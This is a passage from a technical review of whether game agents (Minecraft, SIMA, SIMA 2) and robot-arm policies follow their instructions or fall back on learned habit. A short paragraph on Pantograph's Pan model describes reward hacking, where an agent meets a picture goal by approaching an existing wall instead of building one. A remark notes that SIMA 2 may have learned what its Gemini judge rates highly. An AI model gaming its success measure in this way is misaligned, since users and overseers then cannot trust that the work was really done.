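The free-text test used requests such as "I need some iron ores, what should I do?" With GPT-4V as the planner, GOAP obtained torches in 75% of attempts and STEVE-1 in 66%. GOAP obtained rails in 47% and STEVE-1 in 10%. GOAP also made golden shovels, diamond pickaxes and compasses in 13% to 17% of attempts each, while STEVE-1 never made any of them. The captioned VPT made torches in 11% of attempts and made nothing else.

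STEVE-1's zeros probably come more from trouble with language than from habit. In a separate test of 67 long tasks, an earlier system that combined STEVE-1 with a similar planner succeeded in 11% of the diamond tasks, compared with 13% for Optimus-2. STEVE-1 could evidently do much of what these tasks require when the steps came in a form it could use. Replacing GOAP's language model with a transformer that had not been trained on text also lowered GOAP's success with free-text requests.

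None of this repeats the VPT crafting test. Optimus-2 crafts with a single command, so it doesn't have to drag materials around a window, which is the step where VPT fell back on its learned habit.

### Other policies built on vision-language models

*OmniJARVIS* (2024) connects a language model to the GROOT approach. An encoder turns stretches of play into tokens, which the language model learns to produce alongside words. A decoder trained by imitation then turns the tokens into actions. This lets the language model choose behaviour without handling every key press, but the tokens can lose detail. In Li and colleagues' tests, the tokenised version of GROOT collected 5.8 stone on average, compared with 19.0 for the original, though it did about as well on seeds and dirt.

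*JARVIS-VLA* (2025) has the language model output the controls directly, using 51 special tokens for mouse movements and buttons. Wizwand's *Mine Blocks on MCU* page, which collects benchmark scores, lists JARVIS-VLA's average success at mining logs, dirt and stone as 88%, compared with 54% for GROOT, 36% for STEVE-1 and 29% for a version of VPT with no instruction.

Such scores are hard to interpret because an agent that never receives the request still succeeds in 29% of attempts, simply by doing what players usually do, which is mine. JARVIS-VLA scores so much higher that it is unlikely to be ignoring the request entirely, but some of the improvement may come from better aim or movement.

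More recent models don't necessarily score higher, partly because the tests differ. In *Minecraft Agent*, EmberJin reports that a policy built on the language model Qwen3.5-9B achieved 24.9% success on 202 mining and combat tasks, with only 200 steps per attempt. With the same instructions but a memory of 3 frames instead of 29, the policy succeeded in about 15% of attempts. A low score can therefore result from a short memory as well as from a weak response to language.

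Reinforcement learning addresses the problem more directly, because an agent that does the wrong task earns no reward, however typical its behaviour is. *Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents* (2025) applied it to many automatically generated Minecraft tasks whose goals refer to an object from a different viewpoint. The agents became significantly better at interacting with their targets and could act in worlds they had not trained in.

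### Pan: goals from the start

The agents described so far learned about goals from recordings with known or estimated actions. In July 2026, the robotics company Pantograph released *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model*, which moves this learning to an earlier stage. Its model, Pan, has 4 billion parameters and takes a picture of the desired result as its goal.

Pan first trains on video without actions. Alex, one of the company's founders, put the amount at about 500,000 hours. As in hindsight relabelling, later frames serve as goals for earlier ones. Two things can be learned this way without knowing which keys anyone pressed:

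- How likely a player in the current scene is to reach the goal frame later. This estimate is called a value function. It depends on who is playing, so the model has to infer the player's skill and tendencies from the video.
- What the next frame will probably look like if the player is heading for that goal.

A smaller dataset with actions then teaches the model which controls produce the changes it has learned to predict.

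A value function could make an agent rely less on habit. It estimates p(g|o), the chance of reaching goal g from scene o. Applying it to the scenes that different actions lead to gives p(g|a,o), the chance of reaching the goal after taking action a. An agent that always picked the action with the highest p(g|a,o) would ignore the habit p(a|o). This is like raising λ without limit in STEVE-1's guidance formula, and it carries the same risk of choosing rare actions whose chances of success the model estimates poorly. Predicting the next frame, by contrast, is a form of imitation, so it retains the players' habits.

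Pantograph tested basic skills, building, combat, mechanisms and difficult environments. The goals included a small tower, a longer cobblestone wall and three hoed blocks of soil. Another goal was to add a wooden floor while the agent had an axe, which players mostly use for chopping. According to Pantograph, Pan can fight, find specific objects and build on command, including in environments unlike any it trained on. But Alex called Pan "a lot less consistent today" than the hand-written characters in ordinary games, though capable of more kinds of behaviour.

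Pantograph also discusses reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the measure of success without doing what the user wanted. Picture goals allow this because any action that produces a similar view can count. If the goal frame shows a wall, for example, an agent might walk up to an existing wall instead of building one. Such an agent is pursuing the goal it received rather than acting out of habit, but that goal poorly describes what the user wanted.

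### Does it matter when an agent learns about goals?

Pantograph argues that teaching goals only after pretraining limits how well an agent generalises. STEVE-1 was trained in this order, which is the usual one. Its base model, VPT, learned to play without goals, and STEVE-1 then learned to use them from about 750 hours of play. Pan learned to use goals during pretraining, on over 600 times as much footage, so its training covered far more combinations of scene and goal.

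GROOT offers some support for training with goals from the start. It had goals throughout its training and succeeded at 30% of the 100 tasks, compared with 18% for STEVE-1 when given video clips as goals. But GROOT's goals were also eight times as long and entered the network in more places, and either difference could explain the result. Optimus-2 offers some evidence against training with goals from the start, because it added Minecraft goals after its networks had been pretrained and outperformed GROOT on four tasks, although it had trained on those tasks.

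The claim is plausible for unfamiliar goals, mainly because of the amount of data. A fair test would train two models of the same size on the same video and goals, one with the goals from the start and the other with the goals only at the end. Comparing Pan with STEVE-1 or GROOT can't settle the question, because Pan is also about 16 times their size.

### What a picture leaves out

Pictures are good at identifying one particular thing. *ROCKET-1* (2025) points out that when several objects in view share a name, a written instruction may need a long spatial description to single one out. *Act2Goal*, by Zhou, Chen and colleagues, goes further and calls visual goals "compact and unambiguous" for robot arms, which is reasonable when the whole task is to arrange objects on a table.

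A picture of a new wooden floor in Minecraft also shows the time of day, the item in the player's hand and where the player stood. If the picture was taken at sunset, the user knows that the sunset is irrelevant, but nothing in the picture indicates this. An agent that waits until evening to lay the floor therefore matches the picture more closely than one that starts at noon. GROOT-2's written labels help with this problem because they train the video encoder to keep the parts that people name.

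A single frame also doesn't show how long the task should take. NeuroAI Lab's *Robot Capabilities as Probabilistic Inference over Next Token Prediction* describes a robot model that estimates the time remaining until the goal frame and uses that estimate to choose its movements. The model predicted actions much better with the estimate than with the goal frame alone. The earlier Minecraft agent with a goal-sensitive backbone benefited from a similar estimate.

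"Any" is harder to show in an image or video. One of Pan's goals is to get out of the snow. In words, that covers any place without snow, but a picture has to show a particular place, and the agent may search for that place or settle for a similar one. Cai and colleagues partly expressed "or" with GROOT by joining a video of tree-chopping to one of hunting. Given the joined video, the agent gathered wood in a forest and killed animals on a plain, at about 60% of the rate it achieved with a video of that task alone. The agent's surroundings seem to have determined which half of the video it followed.

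Images and videos can't show "not". A video of someone walking past a tree might mean "don't chop", "explore" or "go to that hill". Cai and colleagues subtracted the effect of a video of aimless travel, but this method is a crude substitute for "not" and requires a recording of the thing to avoid. Typing "don't chop trees" into STEVE-1 has the same problem, because its text-to-goal model has to turn the words into the embedding of some clip. A policy that reads the words directly could in principle learn what "don't" means, but only from recordings in which the word changed what the player did. The videos that Li and colleagues generated for Optimus-2 cover eight tasks, all of which involve collecting something.

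## SIMA, SIMA 2 and Gemini 4: instructions across many games (2024–2026)

The Minecraft agents in the previous sections each learned a single game, while Google DeepMind's SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent) learned to follow instructions in many. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that receives the screen image and a written instruction, and plays with a keyboard and mouse as a person would. Its commercial games include No Man's Sky, a game about exploring planets; Valheim, a survival game set in a world of Norse myth; and Goat Simulator 3, in which the player controls a goat and destroys things. The team also used simpler research environments, such as a simulated house called Playhouse.

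### Instructions from before and after the action

The team paid people to play and recorded them in two ways. In setter-solver recording, two people shared one view of the game, and the setter told the solver, who had the controls, what to do. In the other method, one person played freely. According to Google DeepMind's *A generalist AI agent for 3D virtual environments* (2024), players then watched their own recordings and wrote instructions that would have led to what they did.

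Both methods should tie words to actions much more closely than VPT's captions did, because somebody chose the words to request or describe those actions. But only the setter's instructions caused the actions they were paired with. *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the agent's successor, notes that labels written in hindsight are "not causally tied to the player's intent". A player might run to a spaceship to escape a storm and later label the recording "go to the spaceship". From that recording, an agent could learn to run when it sees a storm, whatever the instruction.

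A setter can also ask for things that players seldom do unprompted. Suppose nine in ten players beside a tree would chop it. Recordings of free play will then show chopping nine times as often as everything else combined, however accurate the labels. If a setter instead asks for chopping half the time and something else the other half, the recordings will show the two equally often. Real setters probably tend to ask for common actions too, so the habit in the recordings may shrink without disappearing.

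### How SIMA acts

Two pretrained networks process the picture. SPARC had learned to match details of images with text, and Phenaki had learned to predict how a video continues. Transformers trained from scratch combine the output of these networks with the encoded instruction and a memory of earlier moments. A policy network then produces eight keyboard-and-mouse actions at a time. SIMA learned by behaviour cloning and was also trained to predict whether it had completed its goal. The team concentrated on instructions that take less than about 10 seconds to carry out.

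During play, SIMA uses classifier-free guidance with the same formula as STEVE-1. In three research environments, the agent did noticeably worse without guidance but still significantly better than an agent with no language. Guidance mattered more for STEVE-1, which collected only a fifteenth as much wood without it. SIMA may have learned a stronger link between words and actions from its recordings, although success on short tasks and the number of logs collected aren't directly comparable.

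### Testing whether the words matter

If a scene contains a knife, a cutting board and a carrot, an agent can guess that it should cut the carrot. Abi Raad and colleagues use this example to explain why a test scene has to allow many different actions. They write that the experimenter should ideally try several instructions from the same starting state. Cai and colleagues did this in effect when they put trees and sheep on one plain.

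Many of the tests in the research environments also include distractors, which are objects the agent could use but shouldn't. If the agent interacts with one, the attempt counts as a failure, even if it might have gone on to complete the task. This rule prevents an agent from scoring 100% by picking up everything in the room. An agent that ignores its instruction can average no more than 25% if the requests cover four objects equally, as with Cai and colleagues' precision score.

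Human judges applied a similar rule to the commercial games. They marked an attempt as a failure if the agent did something irrelevant first, even if it then carried out the instruction. Typically five judges rated each video, and each had played the game for at least 16 hours.

In another kind of test, the experimenter gives the agent one goal and then interrupts with a different one. The agent fails if it continues with the first goal, however competently. Researchers test robot arms in a similar way with counterfactual instructions, but SIMA may have trained on both instructions in similar scenes.

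Some of the automatic scoring was less strict. In No Man's Sky and Valheim, a program often scored tasks by detecting on-screen text, such as the message that appears when a player picks up raspberries. An agent that picks up everything it passes would get credit for "collect raspberries".

Abi Raad and colleagues found that the network's accuracy at predicting human actions in recordings it had not trained on had at most a weak correlation with performance beyond the most basic skills, although this test would have been much easier to run than live play. They note that the VPT team had found the same weak correlation. One likely reason is that the instruction matters at only a few moments. As with the sheep and logs in Minecraft, a network that ignores the instruction loses very little accuracy over a whole recording, and it could make up for that loss by predicting the wobbles of the player's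 mouse slightly better. Small errors also accumulate in live play and take the agent into situations that the recordings don't contain.

The team gave the agent a still image and an instruction such as "jump" to see whether it pressed the right key. This was a useful early check, but it didn't reliably predict success on longer tasks.

### An agent that never received instructions

To find out how much habit alone could achieve, the team trained a version of SIMA with no language input, so it learned p(a|o) across all the training games, and tested it the same way. Google DeepMind describes its behaviour as "appropriate but aimless". For instance, when the task was to walk somewhere, it might gather resources, which players often do.

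The table's first column shows each agent's average performance across seven environments, relative to specialists that received instructions but learned to play only one game. The second column gives success rates on a separate set of No Man's Sky tasks, from "walk forward" to identifying new animals with a scanning visor.

| Player | Average score (specialists = 100%) | Success in No Man's Sky |
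|---|---|---|
| SIMA | about 165% | 34% |
| SIMA with no language | just over 30% | 11% |
| SIMA tested in a game it had not trained on | about 90% | |
| People experienced in the game | | 60% |

The agent without language scored about a fifth as much as the full agent overall and about a third as much on the No Man's Sky tasks. It did significantly worse in all seven environments. The team trained only one agent without language and three copies of the full agent, but the gap in scores is large enough that this hardly matters.

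How much the instruction helped depended on the game. In the 2024 talk *Modern Video Games as a Testbed for Developing Generalist AI Agents*, SIMA researcher Joe Marino said all the tests depended on language, "but to varying degrees". Agents given instructions in an unfamiliar game almost always beat the agent that knew the game but had no instructions. "Almost" implies that in at least one environment, knowing what players usually do helped as much as being told what to do.

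Abi Raad and colleagues conclude that SIMA uses language and that SIMA's tasks require it. The results support both claims on average. The agent's score without language shows how often a task matches what players would do anyway. For example, an agent that wanders about without instructions will often complete the task "walk forward".

SIMA may have walked forward because of the instruction, even if an uninstructed agent would have done so too, so this result doesn't mean that a fifth of its successes were due to habit. The test also shows little about SIMA's failures. SIMA failed 66% of the time on the No Man's Sky tasks, and a pass-or-fail score doesn't show how often it was competently doing some other task.

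The gap may also slightly overstate how much SIMA relied on its instructions while it played. Abi Raad and colleagues cite research in which learning language helped agents even with tasks that didn't require it, so the agent trained without text may have been less skilled as well as unaware of what it was asked to do. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving the trained SIMA agent different instructions and recording which task it then did. But an agent can't work out which of several possible goals the user wants through skill alone, so the instructions must account for much of the difference.

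Even people who knew the game well failed 40% of the No Man's Sky tasks, and some of their failures look like habit. Some players who were told to recharge a mining beam first opened their starship's menu. Others who were told to mine oxygen switched on their analysis visor after scanning. The judges didn't know they were watching people and applied the same rule about irrelevant actions.

### SIMA 2: a language model at the controls

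SIMA learned language only from the instructions in its training data, so it knew few words beyond those. Its successor, SIMA 2, uses a version of Gemini, Google's family of language models, as its policy. Bolton and colleagues started from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast model, and trained it further on recordings of play mixed with ordinary Gemini training data. The model receives recent screen images and the conversation so far, and writes text. A program converts part of that text into key presses and mouse movements. Other parts are replies to the user or reasoning the agent can use later.

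SIMA 2's reasoning can turn an unfamiliar request into a familiar one. When told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it wrote that this meant the red house down the street and walked there. It can also follow instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although its game recordings were labelled in English. It treated a picture of an axe next to a picture of a tree as a request to chop down a tree. These are chosen demonstrations, without success rates, but they show that SIMA 2, unlike Cai and colleagues' agent, isn't limited to a fixed list of commands.

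An agent that can state its goal may still not act on it. In robot policies, Jiang and colleagues could identify the requested object from the network's activity almost perfectly, but the arm usually went to the familiar object. SIMA 2's training includes two steps that should make this mismatch less likely.

In one step, Gemini Pro, a larger model, added reasoning and dialogue to a small set of high-quality recordings to match the actions that followed. Bolton and colleagues call this "bridge data". It includes moments when the player does nothing after finishing a task, to teach the agent to stop. The VPT team had to delete idle moments because their agent copied them too readily, but here they follow a completed instruction, so the agent can associate being idle with having finished.

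The other step is reinforcement learning. Bolton and colleagues placed people in random game situations and asked them to suggest several tasks a player could do from there. The agent then practised such tasks and earned a reward when a program confirmed that it had completed the one it was given. This trains the agent to complete the assigned task rather than to predict actions. Its usual behaviour earns nothing unless it completes that task, which it usually won't when several tasks share a starting point. Some tasks carried extra rewards for following instructions.

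### What SIMA 2's scores measure

Bolton and colleagues also made the tests stricter. In some, the text that signals success must stay on screen for several seconds, so an agent no longer passes by opening the right menu while flicking through all of them. Others limit how many actions the agent can take after finishing. They also added more sequences, in which the agent receives each instruction after completing the previous one and must complete them all. These rules penalise an agent that completes a task only incidentally, and SIMA scored lower on the stricter tests than on its original ones.

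On this harder set, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA, averaged over the games it had trained on, and came close to experienced human players. The human comparison somewhat favors the agent because people had the same time limits, as short as three seconds for some tasks, and lost time to inattention and network delays. They did better when the team removed the limits. SIMA 2 nearly matched people at interacting with things and managing objects, but was further behind in gathering resources and in combat. Hunting a deer in Valheim, for example, requires crouching, approaching from downwind and striking quickly, so failures there probably have more to do with skill than with the instruction.

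Bolton and colleagues compare SIMA 2 with SIMA, people and ordinary Gemini models, but not with a version of SIMA 2 trained without language. Their results therefore don't show how much of the doubled success rate comes from better understanding, better aim or weaker habits. Habit is unlikely to account for much of the score because the scoring is stricter, but the scoring doesn't measure how often the agent fell back on habit when it failed.

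Without training on play, the ordinary Gemini Flash-Lite model completed 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks and the larger Pro model completed 7.0%, even after considerable work on their prompts. These models can understand "gather wood" and have no habits from recorded play to overcome. They fail because they can't control a game character well enough.

Training on play also reduced SIMA 2's general ability. Relative to the original model, its scores fell by about 8% on a coding test, 15% on a mathematics test and 20% on a set of hard science questions. Bolton and colleagues call the loss minor, and it is small compared with that of robot policies that can no longer converse at all, but the drop in the science score is noticeable.

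### Games SIMA 2 had not played

The team also tested both agents in two games neither had trained on, ASKA (a recent game about building a Viking village) and Minecraft. The Minecraft test used 50 kinds of task from the MineDojo benchmark, such as collecting coal or fighting a zombie, with 15 starting worlds for each.

SIMA 2 completed 26 of the 50 kinds of task in at least some attempts, while SIMA completed only two, collecting dirt and fighting a spider. Neither success is strong evidence that SIMA followed its instructions, because VPT collected extra dirt when it aimed badly and hit the ground, and a Minecraft spider will often come to the player. The tasks SIMA 2 completed were much more varied, and included collecting coal, cobblestone and logs, and fighting skeletons.

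In both Minecraft and ASKA, SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points above SIMA's. People who played video games but had never tried these two succeeded on their first attempts in about 19% of a selection of Minecraft tasks and 32% of a selection of ASKA tasks. Bolton and colleagues measured only first attempts because people learned the games within two or three tasks. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from comparing people with the agents, because people failed mostly by running out of time, whereas the agents explored poorly.

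In an unfamiliar game, an agent can't have memorised what players do at a particular spot, but more general habits can still carry over. Players gather wood in Valheim too, so an agent that learned there to approach any tree and hit it would do well at collecting logs in Minecraft. SIMA 2 also had Gemini's knowledge of Minecraft, which is the subject of a great deal of text and video on the internet. ASKA is the cleaner test in that respect because it came out only in June 2024.

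SIMA 2 later practised in ASKA without human recordings. Gemini scored its attempts at a fixed set of tasks from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as a pass, and the agent trained on the scored attempts. The score depended on directness as well as completion, so habitual detours lowered it. SIMA 2 at first passed fewer than a quarter of the tasks and eventually passed all of them, with a higher average score than experienced human players. However, Gemini scored both the training attempts and the final results, so part of the gain could come from learning what Gemini rates highly. In a further experiment, Gemini also chose the tasks. When researchers then gave the resulting agent instructions by hand, it built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than SIMA 2 had before this practice.

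Bolton and colleagues report that SIMA 2 still has trouble with very long tasks that require many steps of reasoning and checks on whether a goal has been met. It also struggles with precise control and complex 3D scenes, and its memory is short because it must respond quickly. Pairing it with Gemini Pro, which watches the game and gives instructions at a slower pace, helps with longer tasks. For example, the pair built a campfire from a diagram.

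### Four Gemini agents and the Ender Dragon

In October 2026, agents that neither look at the screen nor press keys completed a much longer task. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, put four agents, all running Google's Gemini 4 Argon model, in a new Minecraft world with the sole goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, a monster that players can reach only after a long series of steps. MineDojo had listed this in 2022 as a distant "moonshot" goal for AI. The instructions about the game filled one paragraph and included no strategy.

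Each agent wrote short JavaScript programs for Mineflayer, a software library that controls a Minecraft character. A program might tell the character to walk somewhere and mine all the iron nearby, and the agent would then read a text report of what happened. The agents shared notes and used the game's chat to divide up the work. They killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes, having written 2,783 programs and died 605 times.

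This took persistence and skill. To find the underground room that leads to the dragon, one agent threw two magic eyes from different places. The eyes fly towards the room, so the agent estimated its location by calculating where their paths crossed, and was 43 metres off. The dragon killed the agents 69 times, and for hours it kept returning to full health. About 21 hours in, one agent worked out that crystals on top of tall pillars were healing the dragon, and that the team could reach them by stacking dirt. At one point all four agents jumped to their deaths within six minutes to make the game reset the dragon, which had become stuck.

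The run doesn't show whether the agents were following the instruction or habit, though, because defeating the dragon is how players usually finish Minecraft. The completion-time website HowLongToBeat lists a median of 45 hours for the game's main story, and speedrunners compete to finish it in minutes. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini knows a great deal about Minecraft from its training data. If the same agents were told only to play the game, they might well try to defeat the dragon anyway. In terms of Bayes' rule, this instruction favours actions that are already likely, as with the robot for which the cabinet always meant "open the cabinet".

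The session continued for about a day after the win, but the agents ran only 56 more programs, so they largely stopped once they had met their objective. An agent that played purely by habit might have kept mining and building. But many people also stop playing once they have beaten the dragon, so stopping could itself be a learned habit.

A better test would start the same team in the same world with an unusual objective, such as opening the portal to the dragon without killing the dragon, and compare the result with a run that has no objective. The agents might well pass, because they follow unusual requests in ordinary programming work and Mineflayer carries out exactly the action a program names. VPT's crafting error therefore can't occur, so any habit would have to appear in the programs the agents choose to write.

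Mineflayer also made the game easier by reporting blocks hidden behind solid rock and planning routes around obstacles. Faldor and colleagues write that playing from the screen "remains much harder". They describe a single run, on the Easy setting. Two hobby projects had reported dragon kills shortly before, one with a Claude Opus 5 agent that used 37 ready-made Minecraft tools and the other in a fixed world on Peaceful difficulty. Both gave their agents more help than Faldor and colleagues did, and both had the same customary goal.

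## Robot arms that repeat the familiar task: removing and changing the instruction (2026)

The Gemini agents had a goal that Minecraft players usually pursue anyway. Many tests of robot arms have the same weakness. Each scene comes with one task, so a robot can pass by repeating what it practised there. In 2026, researchers checked how much the instruction mattered by removing it and then changing it.

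### Vision-language-action models and LIBERO

The robots in these tests run VLAs. A VLA starts out as a vision-language model, a network that has already learned to relate pictures to text. It splits the camera images into patches and the instruction into words or parts of words, converts each piece into a list of numbers called a token, and passes all the tokens through one transformer. An instruction takes up a few dozen tokens, while the images take up hundreds or thousands. Fang and colleagues suspect that this imbalance reduces the text's influence.

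The output is a movement, given as numbers for how far to shift and turn the gripper and whether to close it. Many VLAs predict a short series of movements at once. They produce these numbers in different ways, as *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) explains. RT-2, an early VLA, outputs movements as tokens, much as a language model outputs words. π0 uses flow matching, which starts from random numbers and adjusts them until they form a plausible movement. OpenVLA-OFT predicts the numbers directly. π0.5 is a later version of π0 whose pretraining also included material from outside robotics.

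Researchers usually pretrain a VLA on recordings from many robots and then fine-tune it on demonstrations of the tasks they want it to do. LIBERO provides such demonstrations and tests in simulation. Most papers report results on four of its suites, or groups of tasks, and *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026) lists ten tasks in each. Every instruction in Spatial is about a bowl and specifies which one. Object varies the item to pick up, and Long combines several steps. In these three suites, the arrangement of the table usually identifies the task. But *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) notes that the ten tasks in Goal, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on the stove, share one scene.

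### What remains without the instruction

Lian and colleagues trained a VLA that never received text. Fang and colleagues removed the text at run time from three VLAs that had trained with it. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Policy | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lian and colleagues' baseline | Present | 97.8 | 98.8 | 92.0 | 97.4 |
| The same design, trained without text | Never present | 90.2 | 99.6 | 86.0 | 9.8 |
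| OpenVLA-OFT | Present | 97.6 | 98.4 | 94.5 | 97.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Deleted | 83.2 | 98.2 | 85.0 | 10.0 |
| π0.5 | Present | 98.8 | 98.2 | 92.4 | 98.0 |
| π0.5 | Deleted | 68.2 | 56.6 | 71.6 | 10.2 |
| π0 | Present | 96.8 | 98.8 | 85.2 | 95.8 |
| π0 | Deleted | 28.0 | 26.8 | 15.6 | 3.4 |

Training a policy without text tests how much of the task it can infer from the scene alone. A policy trained this way scored at least 86% in three of the four suites, so a high score in those suites is no evidence that a robot followed its instruction.

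When the instruction text was deleted, OpenVLA-OFT still averaged 69.1%. Its scores were close to those of the policy trained without text, which suggests that the instruction had little to do with its success outside Goal. π0.5 lost more and averaged 51.7%. Fang and colleagues write that all the policies retain high performance, but π0 averaged only 18.5%, perhaps partly because the empty prompt disrupted it.

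In Goal, a policy without an instruction can't tell which of ten tasks the user wants. Whether it guesses or always does the same task, it can average at most 10% success, and three of the four policies scored within 0.2 percentage points of that. With the instruction, all four scored above 95%, so they can use text when necessary, at least to tell ten practised sentences apart. The other suites don't require them to use the text, just as the Minecraft agent with two landscapes could rely on the snow instead.

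Lian and colleagues also tested their text-free design on 24 simulated kitchen tasks from RoboCasa, where it succeeded in about 45% of attempts, compared with 48% for the version with text. The gap was much larger in tasks that began with an object on a plate, where the text-free policy succeeded in 42% of attempts, against 59% with text. In tasks that ended with closing a drawer, cabinet or microwave, the text-free policy did slightly better, at 54% against 50%.

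### An upper limit on what words can add

Lian and colleagues explain the shortcut with information theory. The entropy H(ℓ|o) measures how uncertain the instruction is to someone who has seen only the scene. In bits, it is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions that person would need to ask to identify the instruction. H(ℓ|a,o) is the uncertainty that remains once the person has also seen what the demonstrator did. The difference is the mutual information, which is how much the action reveals about the instruction beyond what the scene reveals:

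I(ℓ;a|o) = H(ℓ|o) − H(ℓ|a,o) ≤ H(ℓ|o)

The inequality holds because the remaining uncertainty can't be negative. If each scene has only one task, H(ℓ|o) is 0 and so is the mutual information. If ten tasks are equally likely in one scene, as in LIBERO-Goal, H(ℓ|o) is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and the mutual information can be any value up to that.

Mutual information is symmetrical, so it is also how much the instruction reveals about the action:

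I(ℓ;a|o) = H(a|o) − H(a|ℓ,o)

When the training penalty is −log π, using the instruction can lower an ideal policy's average penalty by at most the right-hand side of the bound. The reduction is zero if each scene has only one task. With ten tasks per scene, it is at most 3.3 bits over a whole demonstration, if a stands for all the movements in it. The log 2 limit for the Minecraft agent is the same result with two goals.

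Lian and colleagues overstate the effect of low entropy when they describe it as "theoretically preventing the model from learning any dependency" between instruction and action beyond what the scene explains. The bound describes the recordings, and it means only that using the instruction gives a policy no advantage in training. Suppose a robot has practised picking up sauce from one table and soup from another. A policy that recognises the table fits the recordings perfectly, and so does one that finds the object named in the instruction. The two policies act differently only when someone asks for soup at the sauce table. Which one training produces depends on other things, such as pretraining and network design.

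Policies fine-tuned on LIBERO do differ in this way. When Fang and colleagues asked for a new object in the Spatial scenes, π0 touched it in 70.9% of attempts and OpenVLA-OFT in 6.8%. Lian and colleagues also assume that the bound doesn't settle how well a policy follows instructions, since their remedy is meant to improve instruction-following with the same recordings.

A high H(ℓ|o) makes the instruction useful, but it does not ensure that a network will learn to use it. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a real robot with six tasks, all using the same four objects in the same starting positions. The scene did not reveal the task, yet a policy called VLA-Adapter made the same motion whatever the instruction and never succeeded. The vision-language part of the network stayed fixed during training, and the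 rest did not learn to use its output. The Minecraft agents on the shared plain also often failed to learn to use their instructions.

### Are losses of 0.13 and 0.08 comparable?

LIBERO is small and tidy, so Lian and colleagues also looked for the shortcut in two large collections of real robot recordings, BridgeDataV2 and Fractal. A policy trained without text reached an action loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for one trained with text. They call these losses comparable and conclude that a policy can find visual shortcuts even in varied data.

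The loss was more than 60% higher without the instruction (0.13) than with it (0.08), so the instruction clearly helped the network predict actions. The relative difference in avoidable loss may be even larger, because some of the loss probably comes from variation in how people move, which can't be predicted from the picture or the text. If that variation accounted for 0.05 in both cases, the avoidable loss would be 0.08 without text and 0.03 with it. The pictures evidently reveal a good deal about the task in these recordings, but much less than in most of LIBERO.

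The text-free policy then scored almost 0% in SimplerEnv, a simulation whose scenes look different from the recordings. Lian and colleagues regard this as the key evidence for the shortcut. It shows that a policy without text can fit its training data and still fail elsewhere. But the ordinary version, trained with text, scored 55.2% on the same tasks, so it can hardly have been acting just like the text-free one. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which policies often completed the standard SimplerEnv tasks without an instruction, so the near-zero score may not hold for other policies.

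### New instructions in familiar scenes

Fang and colleagues built a benchmark, LIBERO-CF, to test counterfactual instructions. It keeps LIBERO's scene layouts but assigns 50 different, feasible tasks. Some involve an object that had only been part of the background, some have several steps, and 15 involve objects that did not appear in fine-tuning. They made 50 attempts at each task and scored contact and completion separately, for both the requested task and the old one.

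π0.5 touched the requested object in 30.8% of attempts and the old target in 65.6%. (Both can happen in one attempt.) It completed the requested task in 13.2% and the old one in 60.9%. OpenVLA-OFT was worse, touching the requested object in 4.7% of attempts and the old target in 83.6%. Unfamiliar objects and movements probably explain some of the failures on the new tasks, but they don't explain why the arm so often carried out the old one from start to finish.

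Gripper positions in 50 attempts with π0.5 show the same tendency toward the familiar object. With the original instruction, the grasps clustered tightly around that object. With a new instruction, they were spread around both the requested object and the familiar one. With no instruction, they were again mostly around the familiar one.

Contact with the requested object rose on average after Fang and colleagues removed the old target, but the results differed between policies. π0 went from 70.9% to 92.7%, so the old object's presence explains most of its misses. π0.5 went from 39.3% to 68.5%. OpenVLA-OFT went from 6.8% to 31.9%, so it still missed the requested object in about two out of three attempts with the familiar one gone. It may have been heading for a place rather than an object. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) found that OpenVLA-OFT tends to return to where the scene's original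 task took place, while the π models go to where the requested object stood in training.

*Ground, Guide, Act* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) compared an empty instruction with a new one in the same scenes. The new words had practically no effect on what the arm did in this test. OpenVLA-OFT lifted the old object in 90% of attempts with no instruction and in 94% when asked for a different object, which it never lifted.

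They also checked whether the robots lacked the skill to lift the new objects. A separate program moved the open gripper to a point above the correct object and then handed control back to the policy. On tasks with changed instructions, this raised the share of attempts in which π0.5 lifted the object from 40.0% to 91.5%, so the policy could grasp these objects well enough once the gripper was in the right place.

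Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, wrote 59 new tasks for LIBERO scenes and found that π0.5 succeeded in 21.4% of attempts on them, compared with 93.8% on 40 original tasks. It succeeded in 29.3% of attempts when the new instruction named a different object to pick up, but failed all 260 attempts when the object stayed the same and the destination changed. Hou and Zhao suggest that some of the successes with new objects came from instructions that happened to match patterns in the training data, so even 29.3% may overstate how well π0.5 understood the request.

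### LangForce: rewarding actions that reveal the instruction

Lian and colleagues' remedy, LangForce, changes the training objective. They start from the ratio between the instructed policy and the habit, which Bayes' rule turns into a statement about the instruction:

log [π(a|o,ℓ) / p(a|o)] = log p(ℓ|a,o) − log p(ℓ|o)

The right-hand side is large when seeing the action as well as the scene makes the instruction much easier to guess. Rewarding a large value should favour actions that distinguish one instruction from another. STEVE-1 uses classifier-free guidance to amplify the same ratio during play, whereas LangForce tries to build it into the network.

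To estimate both sides of the comparison, Lian and colleagues add 64 special tokens to the network and let only their output reach the part that produces movements. In this kind of transformer, each token can draw information only from tokens that come before it. If the order is image, special tokens, instruction, the special tokens contain information from the image alone. If the order is image, instruction, special tokens, they contain information from both. The program trains the network both ways and minimises

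0.7 · L(image and instruction) + 0.3 · L(image only) − 0.1 · R

where each L is the error in predicting the demonstrator's movements. The reward R is

R = log p(ℓ|o,q) − log p(ℓ|o)

where q is the output of the special tokens in the image-only version. R is high when q makes the instruction easier to predict. The program doesn't let training raise R by making the second term worse. When the robot acts, it uses only the version with the instruction, so LangForce takes no extra time to run.

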